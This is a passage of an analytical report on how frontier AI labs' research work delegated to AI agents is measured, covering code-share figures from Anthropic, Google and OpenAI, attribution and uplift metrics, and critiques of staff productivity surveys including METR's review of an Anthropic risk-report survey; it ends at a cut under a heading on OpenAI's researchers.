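# Measuring how much of frontier AI labs' research is delegated to AI agents

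## What counts as research work, and what counts as delegating it

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* broadly divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. The term "AI research", used loosely, covers both.

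A few years ago, people did all the research work at frontier AI labs. Then staff began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, running code and using tools, with limited human input. Delegating a task means handing it to an agent while a person sets the goal and judges the result.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much they delegate, which can seem to conflict because they measure shares of different things. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. Three months later, Claude led only about 26% of research and development work by the company's own index, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

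### What staff at a lab do all week

Economists who study automation split jobs into tasks, because machines tend to take over some tasks in an occupation but not others. The standard list of tasks for the US economy is O\*NET, a government database of about 1,000 occupations. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Nearly all work at a lab fits that description. A score for how much of this task AI has automated would combine fixing a broken script with choosing the direction of the next model, and a rise in the score wouldn't show which of the two had changed.

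Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a finer breakdown of research work in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They compiled over sixty tasks from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, and sorted them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

Deciding means choosing what deserves people and chips. Typically, this is a choice such as whether to scale up a new recipe for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. Design means turning that choice into an experiment, with a plan for what to compare and how to measure it. Building means writing the code, trying the change to the model's architecture or assembling a dataset. Running means monitoring training, catching faults and recovering from them, as well as keeping large clusters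 of chips working and finished models available to users. Analysis means working out whether the results support the hypothesis and why the system behaved as it did. Communication can be as simple as writing a memo with the main findings.

These phases take up very unequal amounts of time. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. High-level planning took relatively little dedicated time but was crucial to a project's productivity, while coding, debugging and watching training runs took many hours. All eight expected automation over the following five years to affect implementation, and none expected it to mainly affect forming hypotheses or analyzing results. Eight interviews is a small sample, and agents have improved a lot since 2024, but the finding about time has held up better than the forecasts. Any measure that weights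 tasks by hours therefore gives little weight to planning, even though planning directs all the other phases.

Epoch split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It made the finest divisions among tasks that involve taste, where people disagree most about what AI can do. It considered sorting tasks by stage of training, but "writing code for experiments" would then have appeared under several stages. Epoch presents the list as a first attempt. The list is also based on how people do research now, and Epoch concedes that future AI systems might make progress in completely different ways.

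### From "not used" to "autonomous"

Each task on the list carries a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Level | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
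| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are the authors' own judgments, which they call quite subjective. Even so, the index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses the scale, IT之家 reported.

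Most of the dispute about delegation concerns the step from level 3 to level 4. At level 3, a researcher who wants a new data filter tells the agent what to write, reads it, asks for the next piece and fits the pieces together. At level 4, the same researcher asks for a working filter and judges it when it is finished. The agent may write every line in both cases, so counting the lines it wrote cannot distinguish the two levels.

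It also matters how open the request is. Anthropic describes three grades of work that its employees move through as they gain experience. A beginner gets a specified fault to fix, such as a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude now handles much of the middle grade. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally have taken two to three days.

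People still do most of the work in the top grade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Both companies describe delegating much of the building and running, but much less of the deciding.

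### Five quantities and what each is a fraction of

| Quantity | What goes on top | What goes underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Lines that AI wrote | All lines merged in the period |
| Share of working time | Hours that people used to spend on tasks agents now do | All hours in the old working week |
| Share of tasks led by AI | Tasks at level 4 or above | All tasks on a list, counted singly or weighted, for example by hours |
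| Success rate | Delegated tasks that agents complete | All tasks that people chose to delegate |
| Uplift | What a person produces with AI | What the same person would produce without it |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to collect, but it depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's figure of over 80% covers lines merged to production, while its leaders have publicly said 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. Neither figure includes the hours staff spend on work other than code.

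Working time is easily confused with a related measure, the agent-workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, and OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 of them for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objects that this counts running time and leaves out discoveries, successful experiments and researchers' productivity. The objection is right, because an agent that runs all night and makes no progress still adds more than a workday to the total.

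An agent's success rate depends on which tasks people are willing to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks they receive and fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If researchers delegate more of these coding tasks next month, the average success rate will fall even if the agents are no worse.

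Most people want to measure uplift, but it is the only one of the five quantities whose denominator nobody can observe directly. That denominator has to come from an experiment or from someone's guess about a week of work without AI.

### An invented week

The team in this example is invented. Before agents, each member works 40 hours a week: 16 on coding, 8 on monitoring runs, 8 on analysis and 8 on deciding what to do. Then agents arrive. They write all the code under close direction, which is level 3, and they lead the monitoring, which is level 4. Each person spends 4 hours a week supervising them, and for each person the agents run for 120 hours. The team can now report any of these:

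| Reported figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 100% of code | Agents write every line |
| 60% of the old hours | (16 + 8) ÷ 40 |
| 20% of hours led by AI | 8 ÷ 40 |
| 3 agent-workdays per human workday | 120 ÷ 40 |
| A twofold speed-up | 40 ÷ (8 + 8 + 4) |

All five figures are correct and describe the same week. The twofold speed-up is closest to what an outsider wants to know, but it assumes that the agents' code is as good as the old code and that analysis takes no longer when someone else built the experiment. The table has no success rate because the example doesn't determine one. As long as supervision still took 4 hours, the other numbers would be the same whether the agents finished nearly every task at the first attempt or wasted half of their 120 hours.

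### Why the denominator drifts

The old work now takes 20 hours, which leaves 20 free. Suppose each person spends them directing agents to build dashboards and testing tools. These would have taken 200 hours by hand, so nobody would have built them. The week's output, measured in hours of unaided human work, grows from 40 to 240. Agents lead the monitoring and all of the new work, 208 hours in total, so the share led by AI rises from 20% to 87%. Uplift across the whole week rises from 2 to 6. Yet people still analyze results and choose experiments as they did before, and the dashboards may be worth very little.

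METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separates three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose once they have AI. Uplift in value, which falls between the two, is the gain in what the work is worth. In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change and does nothing for documents. The old day's work now takes 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33%. If the engineer still gives each activity four hours, the new day yields four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by about 41%.

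Those bounds are acceptably close, but they move further apart as AI gets better at one part of the job. When METR assumes that a code change takes five hours before AI and one hour after, the three figures become 67%, 124% and 200%.

The calculation works like a price index. Suppose a task took *t*₀ hours before AI and takes *t*₁ now, and people did it *x*₀ times before and do it *x*₁ times now. Multiplying the time saved per task by the old quantity, (*t*₀ − *t*₁)*x*₀, understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of doing the task more often. Multiplying by the new quantity, (*t*₀ − *t*₁)*x*₁, overstates it because it treats every extra task as if someone would have spent *t*₀ hours on it. The true gain lies between the two and is the area under the demand curve between *t*₀ and *t*₁. In METR's (2026) accompanying mathematical note, the worst case is the "Cadillac task", which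 people never did before because it took too long and now do in bulk. Because *x*₀ is near zero and *x*₁ is large, the overstatement has almost no limit. This ordering of the three measures assumes that people know where AI helps them and spend their time accordingly. If they misjudge it, the order can reverse.

This kind of work is already common at the labs. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but nobody at Anthropic would have spent four years on them, so it would be a mistake to count four years as time saved.

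Usage logs have another bias because they include only tasks that people used AI for. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts from coding agents and warned that, for both reasons, a tenfold time saving on such tasks probably does not mean ten times as much value.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does. That is too harsh when the fraction is measured over a fixed list of tasks. If Epoch's sixty-odd tasks and their weights stay the same each year, producing many more dashboards cannot increase the total. People can still drift toward the quick jobs within a single task, though. METR raises this problem with estimates built on O\*NET's broad categories, and it is another reason to divide tasks finely. The list can also go out of date. Denain, Kwon and Ho suggest that AI systems may not need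 the memo that people write at the end of a project. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect human work to shift toward checking that agents designed and ran experiments correctly, a job that hardly existed when people ran their own.

If the total amount of work used to calculate the delegated share changes over time, forecasters who extrapolate that share may predict runaway progress from many tools that took little effort to build. The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters for oversight because it affects whether a person follows the work as it happens or sees only the result. Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. A single average for a whole lab would hide that difference.

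## The share of code written by AI

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He did not say whose code he meant. Six months later The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Citing industry surveys, the chatbot estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but Amodei's defence of the prediction was also much narrower than "all code".

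In September 2025 Amodei put the share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude really wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Many articles reported the first answer without this qualification.

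Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim that AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code, drawing on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, believed that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90%. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the number somewhere more formal than an interview and to say exactly what it included.

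Anthropic has since published figures of its own, shown here with Redwood's estimate:

| Date | Share written by AI | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines |
| October 2025 | About 50% (Redwood's estimate) | Merged lines |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase |

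Applied to Anthropic alone, the prediction that AI would write 90% of code came true up to a year late. Redwood's guess that it would take nine to fifteen months from March 2025 was closer.

The September figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in the filing, but it is vaguer than Redwood had hoped. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also does not explain how much of Claude's code reaches production without a person editing it. Anthropic warns investors that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no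 third party has verified them.

Google's early statements used another definition. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%, this time describing code for which people had accepted AI suggestions. Accepting an AI's completion of a half-typed line is very different from asking an agent for a working feature, so these percentages are a poor guide to how far Google was behind Anthropic.

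### How attribution moves the number

To report a share of code, a company has to decide which code to count and work out who wrote each line. Anthropic's 80% figure covers only merged lines, not scripts. Anthropic says in a footnote that its tracking misses some lines that Claude wrote. The lines not credited to Claude also include files that no person typed, such as code that other software generates. Anthropic therefore calls the figure conservative.

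An invented example illustrates how much these choices matter. A company merges 100,000 lines of code in a week. AI wrote 85,000 of them, but the company's tracking identifies only 80,000 of those as AI-written. Conventional software generated another 5,000, and people typed the remaining 10,000. Staff also produced 60,000 lines of scripts that they never merged, and AI wrote 57,000 of those.

| Counting rule | Calculation | AI share |
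|---|---|---|
| Merged lines that the company can trace to AI | 80,000 ÷ 100,000 | 80% |
| The same, with the tracking gap closed | 85,000 ÷ 100,000 | 85% |
| The same, without machine-generated files | 85,000 ÷ 95,000 | 89% |
| The same, with scripts added | 142,000 ÷ 155,000 | 92% |

In the example, the share rose by twelve points even though nobody changed how they worked. The gap between Anthropic's "over 80%" in May and "over 90%" in September is about as large. Claude's share probably grew over the summer, since it had been growing for more than a year, but the two figures can't show by how much.

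Even a perfectly measured share doesn't show whether AI is adding to the code people write or replacing it. The AI share is 1 − *h*/*T*, where *h* is the number of lines people write by hand and *T* is the total. Take a team that used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand. If its members still do and agents add 9,000, AI writes 90% of the code. AI also writes 90% if the team's total stays at 1,000 lines and people type only 100 of them. The codebase grows ten times as fast as before in the first case and at its old pace in the second. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the total number of lines as well as the share.

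### Eight times, then forty-five times

Anthropic's figures on volume suggest that much of the change was extra code. Anthropic reports that the number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, gives intermediate figures of 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

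The prospectus has a much larger number for the following quarter. In the three months to the end of September 2026, the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the average for 2024, according to an amended version filed in November and quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

Taken at face value, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, after rising 2.3-fold and then 1.4-fold in the two quarters before. New models could produce a jump like that. But the two multiples may not measure the same thing:

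| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple | 8 | Over 45 |
| Code counted | Lines merged | Volume "contributed" to the codebase |
| Divided by | Active contributors | Engineers |
| Baseline | 2024 in one passage, 2021–2025 in another | 2024 |

The baseline matters least, because output was flat until 2025 and only that year could raise the longer average. If output in 2025 averaged 1.75 times the 2024 level, which fits Kwa's figure for the end of 2025, the 2021–2025 average would be 1.15 times the 2024 level. Eight times that average is about nine times the 2024 level, still far below 45.

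The other differences could matter more. Kwa notes that an active contributor is anyone who authored code in the previous twelve months, so a salesperson who tries Claude once joins the denominator and probably lowers the average. If the prospectus instead divides everyone's code by the number of engineers alone, the same salesperson raises the average. "Contributed" may also include code that the earlier figure left out because it had not been merged into production. A few engineers running large fleets of agents can also raise the company-wide average far above what a typical engineer does. Until Anthropic publishes both quarters under one definition, it would be a mistake to treat the increase from 8 to 45 as a growth rate.

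Combining the volume of code with the share attributed to Claude helps check the attribution, if both cover the same code. If an Anthropic engineer's daily output in 2024 is one unit, it was 8 units in the second quarter of 2026, of which up to a fifth, or 1.6 units, was not traceable to Claude. If people had typed those 1.6 units, they would have been writing more code by hand than before they had agents. That is hard to believe, given that one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Most likely, a good part of the remainder is machine-generated files and lines that the tracking missed. The third-quarter figures leave even more unexplained, up to 4.5 units per engineer. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher than the minimum Anthropic states for each quarter.

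Anthropic warns against treating the volume of code as a measure of productivity. It writes that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which gives them one less reason to pad their code. According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), a Brazilian report based on other press coverage, the company attaches a similar warning to the 45-fold figure, although the report's headline presents that figure as a productivity gain.

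### Is most of the new code worth much?

Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive. Its main argument is that AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of very low-value code, which raises AI's share of the code but adds little to what the company achieves. Staff at an AI company also have reasons to use AI when it doesn't save time, such as learning how to get the most out of it and testing their own product.

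A reader replied that this would require the quality of merged code to have collapsed. The reader argued that developers at good companies are responsible for the code they merge, even when AI wrote it. The reader would be surprised by a gain of less than fourfold if AI really wrote 90% of merged code.

This reply conflates whether code is well made with whether anyone needed it. It has some support on quality. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, although Anthropic says they do not all agree. But well-made code can still be of little use, such as a well-tested dashboard that three people open once. Kwa lists examples from METR, all of which could pass code review: a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web page for watching long agent runs, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics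 for one sanity check.

Code written with AI may also be wordier. In an early 2025 METR experiment, ten open-source developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls that estimate sketchy, and the models used are now old. He also doubts that wordiness explains much of the later growth in code volume, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when volume was 2.5 times the old level.

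Still, the estimate allows a rough calculation. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 units of code per engineer, where one unit is the 2024 output. Suppose one unit is the kind of code people always wrote and the other 3.4 are extra. If the extra code is worth a tenth as much per line, the total value is 1.3 units. If it is worth half as much, the total is 2.7. The eightfold rise could therefore mean a modest gain in the value of code or a very large one, depending on how much the extra code is worth per line, which nobody has measured.

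How people choose to spend their time offers some evidence about that quantity. Engineers who spend an hour on a dashboard presumably think it is worth an hour they could have spent on something else. Kwa argues on this basis that the eightfold rise probably means researchers are more than twice as productive. The argument is weaker if people build tools because building them has become fun, a possibility Kwa takes seriously.

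Evidence that a skilled person would need many hours to reproduce the new code would weaken Redwood's argument, as would evidence that finished products are increasing along with the code. There is some data on both, but none of it comes from inside Anthropic.

### The human hours behind OpenAI's code

OpenAI develops Codex, its coding agent, in a public repository, so outsiders can inspect what its engineers merge. Epoch AI collected 7,524 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that OpenAI merged between April 2025 and June 2026, and focused on 41 core contributors with permission to change the code directly.

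For each pull request, Epoch asked three AI models how many hours one experienced engineer would need to produce the same change without AI tools, and took the middle answer. It told the models to treat line counts as a weak signal, since renaming something across 500 lines is quick while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day. Epoch then divided the hours evenly among the days the contributor worked on the change and added up each person's hours for each day. It also removed six pull requests that brought in code from elsewhere or restored earlier work.

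| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch's main finding is that the share of contributor-days whose work would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours rose from 2% to 8%. The starting figure is unreliable because the first quarter has only 101 contributor-days, and about two of them account for the 2%. Measured from the third quarter of 2025, the rise is roughly twelvefold. Most of it came in early 2026, when output per person at Anthropic was also rising fastest. Two companies with different tools changed at about the same time, which makes it less likely that the growth at Anthropic is only a result of how it counts lines.

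The estimated effort rose even though Epoch's method gives little credit for wordy or mechanical changes, which is a problem for the "cheap" half of Redwood's argument. But the estimates fall far short of a literal eightfold increase. Eight times an eight-hour day is 64 hours of work, while three quarters of contributor-days at Codex in the second quarter of 2026 came to less than 12 hours. These engineers may also write code in private repositories that Epoch cannot see, which would make the comparison a little unfair.

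The hour estimates are uncertain. The three models ranked pull requests in nearly the same order, but the highest estimate for the median one was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were too high by that factor, a 24-hour day would be about 10 hours. When Epoch reran 20 pull requests with longer reasoning, the median estimate changed by about 10%. This shows that the method is stable, but Epoch has no record of the true hours to check its accuracy. The trend is more believable than the level because the same models produced the estimates for every quarter, but it would be inflated if the models overestimate the effort behind the longer changes that agents tend to produce.

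The study can't test whether the code is "low-value", because Epoch told the models to treat every merged change as successful output. A useless feature therefore scores as highly as a useful one that is equally hard to build. Epoch describes its estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved.

### From lines to releases

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied how AI use affects both the amount of code developers write and the software they release. Their central finding, according to Brand (2026) in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, is that AI use raises the number of lines of code more than tenfold but has a far smaller effect on releases on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Brand adds that a release is often not the last step, so the effect on new products and features may be smaller still.

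The effect shrinks between writing code and releasing software, as Redwood's argument predicts. The same pattern would appear if the code were valuable but a later step, such as testing or deciding what to ship, had not sped up. The two explanations have much the same implications for the company's progress this year, but different ones for what comes next. A company that clears a bottleneck can then benefit from the good code that was waiting behind it, but clearing it would not make useless code useful. Anthropic reports that human code review is one such bottleneck.

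GitHub as a whole has seen a similar increase. According to Anthropic, it recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is roughly a fourteenfold increase in the weekly rate, and it would be very surprising if the amount of useful software being produced had grown as much.

Frontier labs may do better than the developers in this research. Their staff have early access to the strongest models and know them well. Much of their code is also for experiments, which can be valuable without leading to a release. For example, a script that shows a training idea doesn't work may save weeks of computing time. A lab's equivalent of a release might be an experiment that settles a question or a change that improves the next model. Brand looked for signs of such progress in about 70,000 papers from open academic research and found no increase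 in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. Brand allows that private labs may have seen most of the gains.

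## Staff surveys, and the experiments that test them

Staff might know whether their work was worth doing, which counts of code can't show. Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff to estimate their uplift from AI. The average answer was about 1.5 in August 2025, and the median was about 4 in March 2026. These numbers are hard to trust because people are poor judges of their own uplift. In a 2025 trial that recorded how long each task took, experienced software developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

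### What Anthropic's staff could hand over in 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures a year earlier were 28% and 20%.

In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude. The questionnaire offered five bands, each 20 points wide, and did not define "fully delegate". Anthropic notes that some respondents may have taken it to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only light checking. This is roughly the difference between levels 5 and 4 on the automation scale. A researcher who could leave 10% of their work to Claude unchecked,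 and another 35% with a quick look at the result, could accurately answer either "0–20%" or "40–60%". The lowest band also includes anyone who could delegate nothing.

The interviews make the low figure easier to believe. Engineers said they worked back and forth with Claude and checked its output, especially on complex or high-stakes tasks. They handed over work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept strategy and design for themselves. So most of the 59% was probably at levels 2 and 3, where a person drives the work or directs it closely.

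The productivity figure is less reliable. Respondents could choose among six bands for getting more done "in the same time", but only one answer for getting less done. The top band covered any gain above 100%, and 14% of respondents chose it. Counting each of them as 300% more productive instead of 100% would add 28 percentage points to the average.

Part of the gain also came from extra work. Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Since Claude was involved in 59% of their work, the extra work was about 16% of everything they did. If an engineer's output rose from 1 unit to 1.5, the extra work would account for 0.24 units and everything else for 1.26. The gain would then be 26% if the extra work were worthless and 50% if it were as valuable as the rest. The extra work included dashboards, but also tests, documentation and small tools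 that speed up other tasks.

Answers about time saved clustered at opposite extremes. Some people said they spent much less time on tasks when they used Claude, while others said they spent much more, usually because they had to debug and clean up its code or work out what it did. The average doesn't show that delegation went badly for this second group on at least some tasks.

The sample probably leaned towards people with strong opinions about Claude. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting in internal Slack channels and another 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 varied teams. Respondents also had to give their names, and Anthropic concedes that employees may have overstated how much the company's own product helps them.

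### Sixteen answers about replacing a junior researcher

Anthropic also surveys staff for its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, as METR (2026) noted when it reported a larger survey of its own.

The Opus 4.6 survey had 16 participants. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent).

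METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but said the survey did little to support it. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a thousand. Even if all 16 people had ticked it, Anthropic could not have concluded from the survey that the chance was very low.

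METR also doubted that people can answer such a question accurately, particularly about what a model they have barely used might do with better tools. It rated both problems as significant.

METR rated the wording and sample size as minor problems. Anthropic told staff in the survey's opening line that it would use the survey to help rule a higher risk category in or out, and the table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might nudge people towards lower estimates. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time.

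Anthropic's handling of the answers is harder to defend. Five of the 16 participants initially chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

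METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five. Even without pressure, following up only the worrying answers biases the result, because someone who ticked "unlikely" by mistake gets no chance to correct it.

Anthropic's only known reply is a pair of corrections that METR expected it to make to the Risk Report: disclosing that one respondent never answered directly, and adding the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements. These would make the report more accurate, but they wouldn't show how the 16 people would have answered if "very unlikely" had been an option. For future surveys, METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, neutral wording and details of how long respondents had used the model.

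METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR also thought that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question by focusing on full replacement. Progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, even if people still chose the direction.

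### Four times the output

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate their gains from AI. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

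It's tempting to compare this with the figure from August 2025 and conclude that uplift rose from 1.5 to 4 in seven months. But Anthropic changed almost everything about the survey:

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 132 engineers and researchers, including product teams | 130 people from research teams |
| Question | How much more they get done in the same time | How much they produce with Mythos Preview and with no AI, on similar projects |
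| Reported result | Average gain of 50% | Median of about 4 times |

In 2025, the highest available answer was "more than 100%", so someone who produced four times as much would have given the same answer as someone who produced slightly more than twice as much. Uplift probably rose, since the models improved a great deal, but these two surveys can't show how fast. The size of the fourfold figure also matters outside Anthropic, because Redwood Research has used it in an argument about AI timelines.

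The 2026 wording was better because it asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which excludes some of the work they do only because AI has made it quick. METR gives an example of how much such work can distort an estimate. An academic spends 10% of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does the rest of the week's work at the usual speed. The academic's uplift is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even though the website may hardly matter.

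Anthropic's wording would rule out the website if it were a separate project, but not an elaborate dashboard built for a research project that was going ahead anyway. Staff who counted such work could report a fourfold gain in output with a much smaller gain in useful research.

### Imagining the same month without AI

METR tried to distinguish AI's effect on the speed of work from its effect on the work's value by asking about both. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. The median estimate of the gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

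If the same ratio held at Anthropic, the fourfold estimate would correspond to a gain in value of roughly 1.9 to 2.7 times. This is only a rough guide, because METR's respondents mostly worked elsewhere and Anthropic's wording had already excluded some of the low-value work.

METR asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should also say that they would have produced half the value. Answers to the questions about months and fractions differed noticeably, which surprised METR and suggests that people don't have a stable figure in mind.

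This is understandable, since nobody at a frontier lab has recently done a month of the same work without AI. Staff are comparing against memories of how long tasks took years ago, when the codebase, the projects and their own skills were different. They may also remember an agent's impressive successes more easily than the half-hours they spent correcting it.

The question "How much faster are you with AI?" is also ambiguous when people run several agents at once. Suppose an engineer takes an hour to fix a bug by hand, while an agent takes an hour and a half. If the engineer sets three agents to work on three bugs, all three are fixed after an hour and a half. Each fix took 50% longer, but the engineer now fixes two bugs an hour instead of one, and could report either figure. Neither figure accounts for whether the engineer did other work while waiting or spent the whole time answering the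 agents' questions.

METR doubted several of the most extreme answers in its survey. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two more because their descriptions of what agents could do seemed implausible. One person appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value.

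METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They know the organization's earlier findings about overestimation, which may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. They may also do work that AI helps with less.

### What OpenAI's researchers have noticed

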